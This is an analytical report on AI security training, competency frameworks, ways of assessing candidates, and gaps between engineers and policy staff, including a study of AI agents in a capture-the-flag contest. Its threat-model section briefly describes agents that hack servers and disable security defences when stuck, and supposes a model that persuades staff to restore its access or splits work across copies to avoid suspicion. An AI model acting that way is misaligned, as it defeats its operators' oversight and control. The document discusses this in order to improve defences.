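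Other providers report how many people used their training or found jobs afterwards. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* says more than 10,000 developers have used its game, in which players attack an application and then repair it. GitHub published that figure when it launched the AI season, so the figure must mostly count people who played earlier seasons on other subjects. *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* reports that 90% of former participants went on to work in AI safety or security. But a selective programme for people who already want such jobs would have a high figure even if it taught them little. SANS and the organisers of the two bootcamps describe what participants should be able to do, but give no test results.

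Evaluation is weak outside AI security too. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 review of American cybersecurity education that found little rigorous evaluation of teaching methods. Nazari and colleagues cite an eight-month study in which employees who had recently completed training were no better at avoiding phishing emails. A course can therefore be well attended and well liked without improving security where its students work.

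### Why a resource hub ranked first

Teachers also duplicate a lot of work by writing their own exercises. A review cited by Wen and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the cybersecurity education papers it examined shared reusable materials. Wen and colleagues have released their own materials, and the Center for Data Innovation wants the US government to provide shared training resources for small academic programmes.

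Gekker and colleagues propose a resource hub for tools, guidance, research and training materials. Each tool would come with a short note on what it is and isn't good for. Software developers who aren't security experts would have a separate "Start here" section with basic checks and safe designs. The hub would link to existing databases of incidents and threats, and could add practical exercises later if enough people used it. One person or a small team could start it.

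The experts on Gekker and colleagues' panel did not think a hub was especially important. They gave it an average importance of 8.75, less than a fifth of the top score. Yet it came first for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29. Rearranging the study's formula shows what the researchers divided importance by:

effort × (existing efforts + 1) = 8.75 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 3.8

The same calculation gives about 14 for red-teaming specifications, 260 for the deterrence strategy and 2,000 for confidential computing. The experts rated confidential computing about five times as important as the hub, but its divisor was several hundred times larger. The hub won because it looked easy to set up and little similar work existed.

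That makes the hub's rank very sensitive to the count of existing efforts. If the researchers counted none, the divisor was the effort score of 3.8. Finding one would double the divisor to 7.6 and halve the hub's score to about 1.15, putting it third, behind auditing protocols (1.74) and red-teaming specifications (1.27). If they had already counted one, finding a second would reduce the score by a third, to about 1.5.

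Executive Offense's *Free AI Security Labs Update* describes one candidate, a curated list of 71 free practical exercises, up from 23 at its launch, along with tools, contests and reading. Its curators check the links and remove duplicates. Gekker and colleagues counted only efforts aimed specifically at the same goal as the panel's project and large enough to make substantial progress towards it. The list arguably meets these criteria, though someone could exclude it because its exercises are mainly about attacking AI applications, while the panel's project includes advice on defending against foreign states.

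The importance score is even less reliable, because it depends on one person's vote. Only one set of votes fits the published average and spread: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and a 1. On the converted scale, the single 5 contributed 100 points to a total of 105. If that person had given a 4, the average would have been 1.25 and the cost-effectiveness score about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

A small hub could still be worth trying, since even a modest benefit would justify a few weeks of someone's time. The better reason to build one is that teachers could stop rebuilding the same exercises, and that doesn't depend on a ranking. The main risk is that the effort score reflects the work of setting up the hub more than maintaining it. An abandoned hub would send students to broken tools and old advice.

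### How quickly courses go out of date

Some material was behind current practice when students first saw it. Nazari and colleagues list several laboratory sessions on fooling classifiers but none on prompt injection or agents, though a lecture did cover attacks on generative AI. The second programme ended two years after Microsoft's red team had moved on to assistants built around language models. Carnegie Mellon's bakery chatbot used an older technique that sorts sentences into product categories. Students can still learn from it how bad training data can corrupt a model, but they would need a different exercise to learn about prompt injection.

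Other lessons last much longer. The incidents in the AI Security Forum's syllabus date from 2010 to 2021, yet checking every request and dividing up a network are still good advice. Geller reports that many of the weaknesses attackers exploit with AI are old, so the basics of cybersecurity remain valuable.

SANS keeps its material current by adding new lessons and exercises, but students receive them only during their four months of access. Gekker and colleagues want every entry in the hub to show when someone last reviewed it, and they want a simple way to flag or retire old material. A recent review date would not show that the reviewer had tested the entry.

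After a course ends, practitioners have to keep themselves informed. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* surveyed 12 professionals, seven of whom said they actively did so. Social media, such as X and LinkedIn, were the most popular sources. News of an attack can spread there within hours, but nobody organizes it into a syllabus or checks that it is correct.

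A doctorate is a slow way to learn AI security. A student who started a 42-month scholarship in October 2026 would finish in spring 2030, and the attacks in the original proposal could be obsolete by then. In the first three months of 2026 alone, LASR invited work on agents, AI infrastructure and supply chains. But a doctorate trains students to investigate attacks that no course covers yet.

A teacher with only a few hours does best to build them around a lasting method and treat the examples as replaceable. Wen and colleagues' scanner and the settings it looks for may change with the next version of the agent software. Their worksheet has questions about what an agent skill is for, what it permits, how that could cause harm and what to do about it. Those questions could stay the same for years while the teacher brings in new agent skills every term.

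## How is competence defined and tested?

Employers need a description of the job to judge whether someone who has finished a course can do it. American employers can start from the NICE (National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education) Framework, a competency framework published by NIST. It covers all of cybersecurity, and AI security is one small part.

### How the NICE Framework works

NIST's *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)* consists of short task, knowledge and skill statements. A task is a piece of work, such as "Develop cybersecurity success metrics". Knowledge is what a person must understand to do such work, and a skill is what they must be able to do, such as evaluating whether a supplier is trustworthy. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) lists 962 task, 693 knowledge and 556 skill statements after a revision in April.

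NIST groups these statements into work roles and competency areas. A work role resembles a job and lists its tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. A competency area covers a subject, such as cryptography, and lists only knowledge and skills. *NICE Framework Competency Areas*, a guide from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, suggests using the areas to plan careers, find gaps in training and assess learners. An employer can therefore use the AI Security area as a checklist of what an applicant should know, but not as a job description.

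When NIST introduced the 11 competency areas in March 2024, AI Security had only a title and a description. NIST published a draft list of statements in June 2025, in *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment* (2025), and the final list in December. The final list has 70 knowledge and 20 skill statements, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025). NIST wrote 38 of these 90 statements for the update, and the other 52 were already in the framework.

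*Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a blog post by the security company Network Intelligence, gives examples from the June draft. The new skills included writing prompts for generative AI systems and identifying possible mistakes or hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in their output. The statements carried over included knowledge of cybersecurity vulnerabilities and of risk management frameworks. NIST may have reworded some of these before December.

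### From containing AI to using it well

The area's original description, which CISA reproduces, covered the ability "to secure Artificial Intelligence (AI) against cyberattacks", to keep it adequately contained, and to reduce the threat from AI systems or users with malicious intent. Since December 2025, the description has covered understanding AI systems and using them securely, so that people get as much good from AI as possible at little risk. The old wording clearly fits an engineer who keeps an agent away from the payroll server. The new wording is at least as good a fit for an office worker who checks a chatbot's summary for mistakes before sending it to a client.

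CISA's guide shows the description from an older edition of the framework, so employers who consult different government websites could test applicants for different things.

Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, had described a plan in June 2025 that may explain the change. She wrote in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* that the area would hold a broad, basic set of statements, and that NIST would add statements to the work roles on defending AI against attack and using AI for defence.

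By May 2026 the NICE Framework still had no work role for AI security. NIST's *NICE Framework Public Comments* lists three new roles that NIST proposed over the winter, covering supply chain risk, general risk management and the running of training programmes. Only the supply chain role appeared in the April release. The summary of that release mentions an update to AI Security, but the sentence repeats the December text word for word, and NIST's *Change Logs* records no change to the area since December. ATARC (2026), an American non-profit that brings together government and industry, recommends a new "Cyber-AI" work role with entry, intermediate, advanced and executive levels and a matching curriculum.

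Employers looking for intelligence skills have even less guidance. In March 2025 NIST removed two categories of work role, cyberspace intelligence and cyberspace effects, and referred readers to the Defense Department's framework for them. Five categories remain, ranging from governance to investigation (NIST, 2025). A laboratory that wants someone to track foreign hacking groups may have to base the job description on the military framework.

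### The Defense Department's AI roles

Unlike NIST, the Defense Department has work roles devoted to AI. As its framework stood in July 2025, five of them included "Knowledge of AI security risks, threats, and vulnerabilities and potential risk mitigation solutions", according to DoD Cyber Exchange, the department's website for its cyber workforce. The department treats this knowledge as core for four of the roles:

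- the AI Adoption Specialist, who supports people using AI tools
- the AI Innovation Leader, who sets plans and policy
- the AI Risk & Ethics Specialist, who assesses technical and social risks
- the AI Test & Evaluation Specialist, who checks that systems are robust and secure

The fifth is the AI/ML Specialist, who designs and builds AI applications. For this role the department lists the same knowledge only as "additional", meaning that it depends on the post. The department thus expects someone who helps staff use an AI tool to know about its security risks, but not necessarily someone who builds the tool. Builders may work beside a cybersecurity specialist who has this knowledge. But builders decide early on what a system can read and do, and a mistake in those decisions may be hard to fix by the time a tester finds it.

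DoD Cyber Exchange's entry for one of these roles, *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, comes close to describing socio-technical skills. It includes knowledge of how to measure a model's effectiveness, handle health records and other personal data, and correct unintended bias, and of what can happen when a model is given a case it can't handle. It also includes skill in assessing AI for bias or ethical concerns.

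### Statements an examiner can use

NIST's June draft includes the statement "Skill in developing prompts for generative AI systems", which would be hard to test as worded. Anyone who has typed a question into a chatbot could claim this skill. Examiners would have to decide for themselves what the prompts are for and how good they must be, and they could decide differently.

NIST has been deleting skill statements it considers overly broad, including "Skill in implementing countermeasures" in December and "Skill in allocating resources" in April. It also rewrote "Skill in creating policies" to specify policies that reflect legal, regulatory and organisational requirements. An examiner could test the revised skill by giving a candidate a law, a company's rules and a draft policy that conflicts with one of them.

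A framework can also describe levels of ability, as *AI Security Literacy* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) does for schools. At the lowest level, a learner recognises that a small change to an input can break a model. At the next, the learner carries out such an attack and applies a defence. At the highest, the learner tests the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, and reports both the result and the attack used.

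An experiment by Yocam and colleagues illustrates why the highest level includes naming the attack. Their image classifiers were right 79.3% of the time on unaltered pictures. When an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 2 steps out of 255, accuracy fell to 19.7% if the attack calculated its changes in one go and to 8.1% if it refined them over ten rounds. A candidate who reports only the 19.7% makes the classifiers look more than twice as robust as the 8.1% suggests. An examiner can mark that omission, but a criterion such as "knowledge of robustness" is too vague to mark.

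The framework is still a proposal. Yocam and colleagues write that frameworks for AI security literacy are "asserted first and validated later, if at all", and they have not shown that any of their six dimensions measures a distinct ability in learners. The surveys and experiments they used show that the problems are real, which is a reason to teach the subject, but they do not establish whether someone rated at the highest level is better at the work.

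### One skill, five tests

Suppose a company needs someone who can find and fix prompt injection vulnerabilities in an AI assistant that reads email. It could assess candidates with a multiple-choice exam, a practical exam, a contest, a portfolio or an interview.

In a multiple-choice examination, candidates might read a description of an AI assistant and choose which of four controls would best limit the damage from an attack. A computer can mark thousands of papers consistently, and one examination can cover a whole framework. But recognising a good answer is easier than thinking of one. A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average (50% + 50% × ¼). If nobody supervises the examination, candidates can use a chatbot to answer the questions they don't know.

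In a practical examination, the candidate gets a working copy of the assistant and an afternoon to attack and repair it. The examiner can check that the repair stops the attack and that ordinary email still gets through, since a filter that blocked every message would also stop the attack. This is the closest of the five to the job, but it is expensive to build and mark. One afternoon also covers only one or two problems, so a candidate who has recently seen a similar fault has an advantage.

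A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) would hide a string of text in the mailbox and give points to whoever extracts it. Scoring is instant and objective, and the puzzles attract people who like the work. But contestants usually don't have to repair the assistant or explain the flaw to its owner. They also lose nothing by trying something reckless that could delete a customer's mail at work.

A portfolio might contain flaws the candidate has reported, tools they have written and a redacted audit. It can show months of work, including the candidate's writing, but the employer can't easily tell how much of it came from colleagues or from AI. The people with the most relevant experience may also have the least to show, since an engineer who guards model weights at a leading laboratory, for example, is unlikely to be able to publish their methods.

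An interviewer can test how a candidate reasons by changing the problem partway through. After the candidate has explained how to secure an AI assistant, the interviewer might add that it now has access to the payroll, and ask what should change. Such questions are hard to prepare for, but they work only if the interviewer can tell whether a confident answer is also a good one. Asking every candidate the same questions, and agreeing beforehand what a good answer contains, makes comparisons between candidates fairer.

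All five, except perhaps the contest, can be adapted for policy specialists. For example, an examiner could give the candidate a requirement for "adequate" protection of model weights and ask them to rewrite it so that an auditor can check it. An engineer and an auditor could mark the result together.

Since the formats have different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them. A cheap examination can reduce 100 applicants to 30, who can then take a practical exercise and an interview. The AI Security Bootcamp's organisers chose their participants in much the same way.

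### What a certificate tells an employer

A certificate is only as informative as the test behind it. CISA's training catalogue includes two certificate courses in AI security from one vendor. The objectives of the first, a self-paced course, include mastering AI-driven threats, designing secure AI systems and applying ethical hacking techniques to AI applications. CISA also links this course to NICE statements. The second course is instructor-led, and its listed objectives include understanding basic concepts, exploring ethical considerations and being able to design secure AI architectures.

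Objectives like these describe what a course covers, but not what a candidate had to do to get the certificate. An examiner could test "designing secure AI systems" by showing four diagrams and asking which is safest, or by giving the candidate two days to build a system that a red team then attacks. The certificate could have the same wording in both cases, so an employer should find out whether the examination was practical, whether anyone supervised it and whether candidates could use AI.

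Linking certificates to the NICE Framework helps people find ones on the right subject. NIST's *NICE Framework* page offers a spreadsheet that compares industry certifications with work roles. AI security is not one of those roles, so a certificate in it has no obvious place in the spreadsheet. Even a perfect match would show only that the examination and the framework cover the same topics.

### A contest with AI assistants

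Employers have often treated success in capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions as a sign of practical ability, since the puzzles imitate real vulnerabilities and contestants can't solve them just by sounding knowledgeable. AI assistants have made the results harder to interpret. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied this in a 24-hour contest on a university campus.

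Of the contest's 95 participants, 41 joined the study, including 34 undergraduates. The contest had 17 challenges, worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points each and 7,700 in total. The organisers had all of them written for the event, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Participants could use an assistant that ran on three of Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 people.

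Before the contest, participants rated their knowledge of CTF subjects and reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI, which the researchers used to measure AI expertise. Most of the highest scorers rated their knowledge highly and reported solving many challenges with AI. Contest experience mattered less, since eight of the ten best individuals had attended two or fewer contests.

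Skill at directing AI seemed to make up for much of what people didn't know about security. Among those who reported little security knowledge but high AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Among those who reported little of either, 85% solved one challenge or none. Two of the three people who knew security but had little experience with AI also solved one or none, though three people are too few to support a conclusion.

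These figures contradict each other. Tang and colleagues count 22 participants with low security knowledge and 22 with low AI expertise. If only three people were strong in security and weak in AI, then 19 were weak in both, which leaves three who were weak in security and strong in AI. A group needs at least 11 members to produce both 64% and 91%, so three is too few. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the researchers grouped participants inconsistently. The pattern may survive a correction, but its reported size is unreliable.

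The measure of AI expertise is also hard to interpret. Anyone who has solved more than ten security challenges with AI has also had practice with security challenges, so part of what looks like skill with AI may be familiarity with this type of puzzle. The study did not assign participants to use AI well or badly. It also derived individual scores from team results, so some participants may have received credit for a teammate's work.

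The chat logs are better evidence because they record what people did. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, the typical participant ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. Users with high AI expertise succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with low expertise.

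Weaker teams tended to give the model the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This succeeded less often than novices' attempts did overall. Stronger teams gave the model information it didn't have. For example, one team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed a few of the logs and thought such clues set the best teams apart. Contestants need some knowledge of security to notice them.

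One participant with no background in any of the subjects used the assistant differently, asking it for explanations and then applying them to the next task. This person solved several challenges and finished second among those with no experience.

### When the AI plays alone

Tang and colleagues also tested four AI agents on the challenges, running each agent on all three models with no human help. The best of the 12 combinations solved 12 of the 17 challenges for 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95 in fees. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better.

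The best agent's developers then retried the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching and stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won. This was not a fair comparison, because they already knew which challenges needed attention, but one of the two shows what a person can add. The agent had to find a password in a program that opens a window on the screen. Its computer had no display, and it used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code.

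The person saw that the agent kept working on the wrong problem. Noticing this is a skill an employer might well want to test. An ordinary contest score doesn't isolate it, because a high score could come from security knowledge, skill at directing AI, or access to a better agent than the other teams had. When people compete from home, the organisers can't easily tell these apart.

Tang and colleagues suggest challenges that people can solve but that are hard for agents to operate, such as working through several steps in a web browser while the server changes state. This would restore some of the contest's validity, but only until agents can complete those steps too. A more durable solution is to test people twice, once with AI and once without, and report both scores. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which AI hints helped beginners fix programs, but the advantage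 disappeared when the hints stopped.

Whether the score with or without an AI agent matters more depends on the job. A red-teamer who will always have an agent should probably take the test with one. An incident responder may have to work after an intruder has tampered with the company's AI tools, or after a manager has cut the network connection, so needs some ability to work without them. Examiners should also test whether both check what the AI tells them. In *Aware but Unprepared*, the instructor secretly alters the assistant to recommend insecure code. That method would work here, and someone who runs every suggestion within 23 seconds would do badly.

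### How much a pass is worth

When few candidates are competent, even a fairly accurate test can pass many who are not. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are competent, and a test passes 90% of the competent candidates and 20% of the rest. Then 18 competent candidates and 16 others pass, so only 18 of the 34 who pass, or 53%, can do the job.

Now suppose that candidates can use AI during the test, and that it lets 60% of the 80 who can't do the job pass but doesn't help the 20 who can. The same 18 competent candidates pass, along with 48 others, so the share of those passing who can do the job falls to 27% (18 of 66). Picking candidates at random would give 20%, so the test is now only slightly better than chance, although it still passes nearly all the competent candidates.

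The general formula is

share competent = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of candidates who are competent, c the share of competent candidates who pass, and f the share of the others who pass. The result depends heavily on b. If half of the 100 candidates had been competent, the original test would have passed 45 of them and 10 others, and 82% of those who passed would have been able to do the job. A certificate that works well for a company with a strong pool of applicants may therefore disappoint one that advertises to everybody.

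A second test can screen out most of those who passed without being competent. Suppose the 66 who passed with AI take a supervised practical exam without it, and that this again passes 90% of the competent and 20% of the rest. About 16 competent people and 10 others would pass, bringing the competent share back up to 63%. But the employer would have turned away four of the 20 competent candidates. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the second test uses similar puzzles, people who passed the first by luck or memory may pass it too.

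The example assumes that the 32 extra people who pass with AI can't do the job, which Tang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. If the job consists of the same kind of problem and the company provides the same AI, some of those people may be good employees. The 27% figure is right only if competence includes something the AI can't supply at work, such as noticing that its answer is wrong. An employer has to decide whether it does before choosing a test, because a score that is evidence of competence for one job can be nearly meaningless for another.

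### Who judges the candidates?

Choosing a test and interpreting the results takes technical knowledge. According to the Institute for Law & AI, hiring managers in the US government often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and evaluate AI security specialists quickly. They may have to rely on details that are easy to read on an application, such as a degree, a well-known former employer or a certificate. A portfolio of security flaws that a candidate has found is little help to a manager who can't tell how hard they were to find.

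Even the government's faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. In a crisis, a manager would be under pressure to skip whatever takes longest, which is likely to be the practical test. Agencies may also compete for the same few people without knowing it.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that agencies check whether their hiring managers have the necessary technical fluency, and that Congress pay for recruiters with relevant expertise and for training existing staff. EDUCAUSE's *AI Security for Higher Ed*, a 2026 workshop for universities, offered training of this sort to hiring managers as well as security staff. Participants attacked language models, then used a worksheet to match what they had done to NICE's AI Security area. A manager who has tried a prompt injection will find it easier to follow a candidate's account of one.

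An agency could also borrow an expert to mark a practical exercise or sit in on interviews. This is probably the quickest remedy, although an outside expert may favour former colleagues or people who think alike. Borrowed experts can't fully replace expertise within the agency, because an agency that can't judge a candidate will also have difficulty judging the candidate's work. Federal guidance requires agencies that give contractors critical work to keep enough capable employees to evaluate it, so that the contractors don't become the real decision-makers.

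The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps whose members would train together regularly. This training would give managers better evidence of competence than a certificate does, because the government could see how members handled a realistic incident before it needed them for a real one.

### Do certificates predict performance at work?

The most useful thing to know about a certificate would be whether people who hold it do better work than similar people who don't. A match with the NICE Framework can't establish this, and neither can a list of objectives or a low pass rate, since an exam can be hard for reasons unrelated to the job.

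An issuer could check whether its examination predicts job performance by testing new employees whom companies had already hired on other grounds, and keeping the scores secret. A year later, assessors who didn't know the scores would judge the employees' work, for example by counting how many planted flaws each one found or by marking their incident reports. If high scorers did clearly better, the examination would have predictive validity for that job. The issuer would have to repeat the study from time to time, because better AI tools could change both the examination and the work.

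Keeping the scores secret matters because employers normally see only the people they hire. In the example of 100 candidates, the first test raised the share of competent people from 20% of all candidates to 53% of the 34 who passed, and only two of the 66 who failed were competent. An employer who hired all 34 would find that 16 of them couldn't do the job, and might conclude that the test was useless, because the employer would never meet the 66 who failed and so couldn't know how much the test had helped.

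An issuer that advertises its certificate as proof of ability at work should be able to produce a study like this, and an employer can ask to see it. Without one, a certificate is enough reason to give someone a practical test. A small company can't run such a study on its own hires, because five or ten people a year would reveal only a very large difference. It can instead pay its finalists to spend a day on a problem its own staff have already solved, using the AI tools they would have in the job, and ask the person who solved it to mark the results.

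## How do gaps between technical and policy specialists affect security?

A company can hire capable engineers and policy specialists and still have weak security, because each group relies on the other for things it can't easily check. A policy specialist may write a requirement so vague that an engineer can meet it with weak protection. A team that lacks one kind of specialist may write an incomplete threat model and defend against the wrong attack. A manager who misreads a test result may release a system that the testers would have held back. A risk can also go unaddressed if every team thinks another is dealing with it.

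Researchers have documented many misunderstandings of this kind, but they have rarely measured the damage.

### An order to "adequately protect" model weights

Gekker and colleagues say a standard should avoid wording such as a duty to "adequately protect" weights. A government could send an order in those words to every company that trains leading models.

The official who drafted the requirement was thinking of a foreign intelligence service, and may have chosen "adequately" on purpose, because any named technology would soon be out of date or because several ministries couldn't agree on anything stronger. The company's security engineer knows none of this, only what business customers usually ask for, and so encrypts the stored weights, adds a second step to the login and writes a policy that describes both.

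The order contains no test for whether this is adequate, so the auditor compares the company's servers with its own policy, finds that they match, and passes the company. The official sees the pass and stops worrying about theft.

But servers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Suppose 400 employees and programs can read the decrypted copy. A spy who steals one of their logins or bribes one of the employees can take the weights without breaking any encryption. Nobody in this example was careless, but the official didn't tell the engineer who the attacker was, and the engineer didn't tell the official where the decrypted weights were.

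An engineer and an official could sincerely agree that a model's weights need "adequate" protection while having in mind security levels that are years of work apart. Using RAND's scale of security levels, Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could reach level 3, which defends against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year. They estimate that level 4, against highly sophisticated attackers, would take two to three years, and that level 5, against states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and need government help. The engineer could be working towards level 3 while the official imagines level 5.

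To make the order checkable, they have to agree on what kind of attacker to assume, then restate each duty as something an auditor can observe. The version below assumes an attacker who has taken over one employee's account. Its figures are illustrative.

| Duty | Measurable control | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Know where the weights are | A register of every copy, updated daily | Search the network for copies missing from the register |
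| Limit who can take them | At most 20 people can request an export, and a second person must approve it | Try to export a dummy file with one approval |
| Make stored copies useless to a thief | Encryption, with the keys in a separate hardware device | Try to open a stored file without the device |
| Slow down a theft | Servers that hold weights send out at most 100 megabits a second | Send test traffic and measure it |
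| Notice a theft | An alert within an hour of any unapproved copying | Copy a dummy file without warning and time the alert |

The limit on outgoing traffic makes a one-hour deadline useful. Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, compared with 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. If the company stops a thief after an hour at the slower speed, the thief has less than 5% of the file. The engineer has to confirm that the model's ordinary answers still fit under the limit.

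A thief could copy at one megabit a second, stay far below the speed limit that triggers the alert, and finish in about three months. The alert therefore has to depend on the total each account has copied as well as the speed. A cybersecurity specialist would probably notice this at once, but an official drafting the rule alone might not.

A company can meet every measurable control and still have a vulnerability that none of them covers. Gekker and colleagues warn that audits can become a box-checking exercise, in which companies improve their scores more than their defences. They propose future research on whether companies that do well in audits have fewer security incidents. The order could reduce the problem by keeping a statement of its purpose, which is to stop a named kind of attacker from copying the weights, and by requiring a red team to try to copy them.

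Some experimental evidence suggests that explicit requirements change what people build. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Naiakshina and colleagues with small groups of computer science students. The students' use of security measures rose significantly only when someone explicitly asked for them, and knowing about security did not guarantee secure software.

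Many software projects seem to skip the discussion needed to set security requirements. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2021 review by Khan and colleagues that reported poorly negotiated security requirements with a frequency of 46% and unvalidated requirements with a frequency of 40%. These are probably percentages of studies that mention each problem, so they don't measure how many projects have it.

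### Security, safety and control

A requirement can also fail because a familiar word means different things to different readers. Gekker and colleagues point out that "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Auditors use the word for any safeguard, including a locked door. An official who asks a company about its "AI controls" could therefore get a long, accurate list of passwords and locks, even though the company has no way to stop its own AI agents.

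"Alignment" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that a system follows its user's wishes or that it respects society's values. An agent that does what a fraudster asks is aligned only in the first sense. If a supplier promises an "aligned" agent, a bank's lawyer might wrongly conclude that it will refuse to help with fraud.

Many people use "security" for protecting against deliberate attacks and "safety" for preventing accidental harm. Suppose a law requires companies to report "security incidents" within three days. A company's AI agent, told to free up storage, deletes a clinic's appointment records. The security team finds no attacker and reports nothing, while the safety team has no legal duty to report. The regulator never learns that agents with permission to delete files can destroy records. Other clinics therefore keep granting that permission, and an attacker can later exploit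 it.

A glossary would help with some of this. But Gekker and colleagues accept that some disputes over words reflect real differences in assumptions or goals, which definitions can't settle. For instance, two teams may disagree about whether a misbehaving agent is a security problem because the answer determines whose budget pays for the repair. Gekker and colleagues propose testing whether clearer definitions improve understanding, but report no such test.

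### Threat models with a specialist missing

Gekker and colleagues warn that a missing specialist can make a threat model too abstract or too narrow. For example, suppose a company wants to know how its coding agent could attack the servers the agent runs on. The company's machine learning researchers might warn that the agent could turn to hacking when it gets stuck. This worry is realistic, since Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defences to get past obstacles. But the engineer who runs the servers can't tell from the warning which permission to remove or which log to watch.

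Cybersecurity specialists working alone might find that the agent's account can reach the backup server, demonstrate the attack and remove the access. They might then treat the agent like any other program. But a more capable model could persuade an employee to restore the access, or divide the work among copies of itself so that no single copy looks suspicious.

In both cases the missing knowledge is technical. The gap is between two technical groups, so hiring someone to translate between engineers and officials wouldn't close it. Policy specialists can help with other omissions. For example, engineers who list only hackers as threats may forget that a foreign government could threaten an employee's relatives. Gekker and colleagues want an American deterrence strategy to address coercion of staff, among other hostile acts.

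A team that bases its threat model on academic papers could also spend its budget on the wrong attacks. Appel reports that most research on attacks concerns inputs that fool a finished model, while practitioners worry most about poisoned training data and stolen models.

### Test results that decision-makers misread

Suppose evaluators give a model 50 chances to break into a practice network, stop each attempt after an hour and record no successes. Their full report mentions the time limit, but a two-line summary for the company's board leaves it out and concludes that the model "cannot carry out network intrusions". The board approves the release without extra monitoring, and attackers then run the model for days at a time.

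The summary would be too strong even if it covered only one-hour attempts. A model that succeeds 6% of the time still has almost a one in 20 chance of failing 50 times in a row (0.94<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.045). An evaluator would know that "no successes in 50 attempts" doesn't rule out a 6% success rate, but a board member might not.

Overestimating a model's danger can also weaken security. If an official learns that a model found 200 vulnerabilities in a test and bans it as a hacking tool, defenders can't use it to find and fix the same flaws.

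Technical specialists also misread results. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away a model's suspicious behaviour. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what they meant, then defended the model with the ones they picked. Teaching statistics to board members would not have prevented either mistake.

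### Risks that no team owns

Suppose a retailer buys a chatbot. Its lawyer adds a contract clause requiring "industry-standard security" and expects the engineers to check what the supplier does. The engineers assume the contract makes the supplier responsible. The supplier secures its own servers but can't see that the retailer has connected the chatbot to its order database. Nobody tests whether a customer's message can make the chatbot reveal other people's orders before an attacker tries it.

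All three did part of the job, and each could point to a document that seemed to cover the rest. The unpatched NHS computers in the WannaCry attack are a real example of a similar pattern, but one example isn't enough to show how often risks that nobody is responsible for lead to harm.

### What practitioners reported from 2020 to 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft's interviews at 28 organisations, which later studies often cite. The interviewees at each organisation were the developer who built its models and the person who secured its infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 considered the security of their AI important, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools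 to secure their systems.

The interviews also revealed misplaced trust. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits could already withstand attacks, because large companies publish them. One organisation that bought machine learning as a service expected its supplier to make the models robust. In both cases, teams believed someone else had dealt with the risk, although the study did not check what the suppliers had done. The sample contained no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, so conditions elsewhere may have been worse.

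In an online questionnaire by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two-thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the four attacks listed, as Appel notes. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning, but not with level of education. Participants were unsure how to apply the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to their work. Of the findings from these years, this uncertainty about the GDPR comes closest to showing a gap between engineers and lawyers.

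Some practitioners may have been less protected than they thought. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) is based on 15 interviews, in which 13 people mentioned a defence. All 13 named an ordinary one, such as encryption or passwords, and only eight interviews included a defence specific to machine learning. Nine of the 15 believed they already had techniques that worked as defences. But a password won't stop a legitimate customer from feeding misleading examples to a model that learns from its users.

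*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks as well as opinions. Organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. The sample was larger than that of Boenisch and colleagues, which Grosse and colleagues give as 83 people and *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* gives as 72.

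Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* to find out why companies left their models undefended. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none monitored their models for attacks. Some misunderstood the attacks, so they applied the wrong threat model and overlooked vulnerabilities. It was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model, and the machine learning and security teams worked in isolation from each other.

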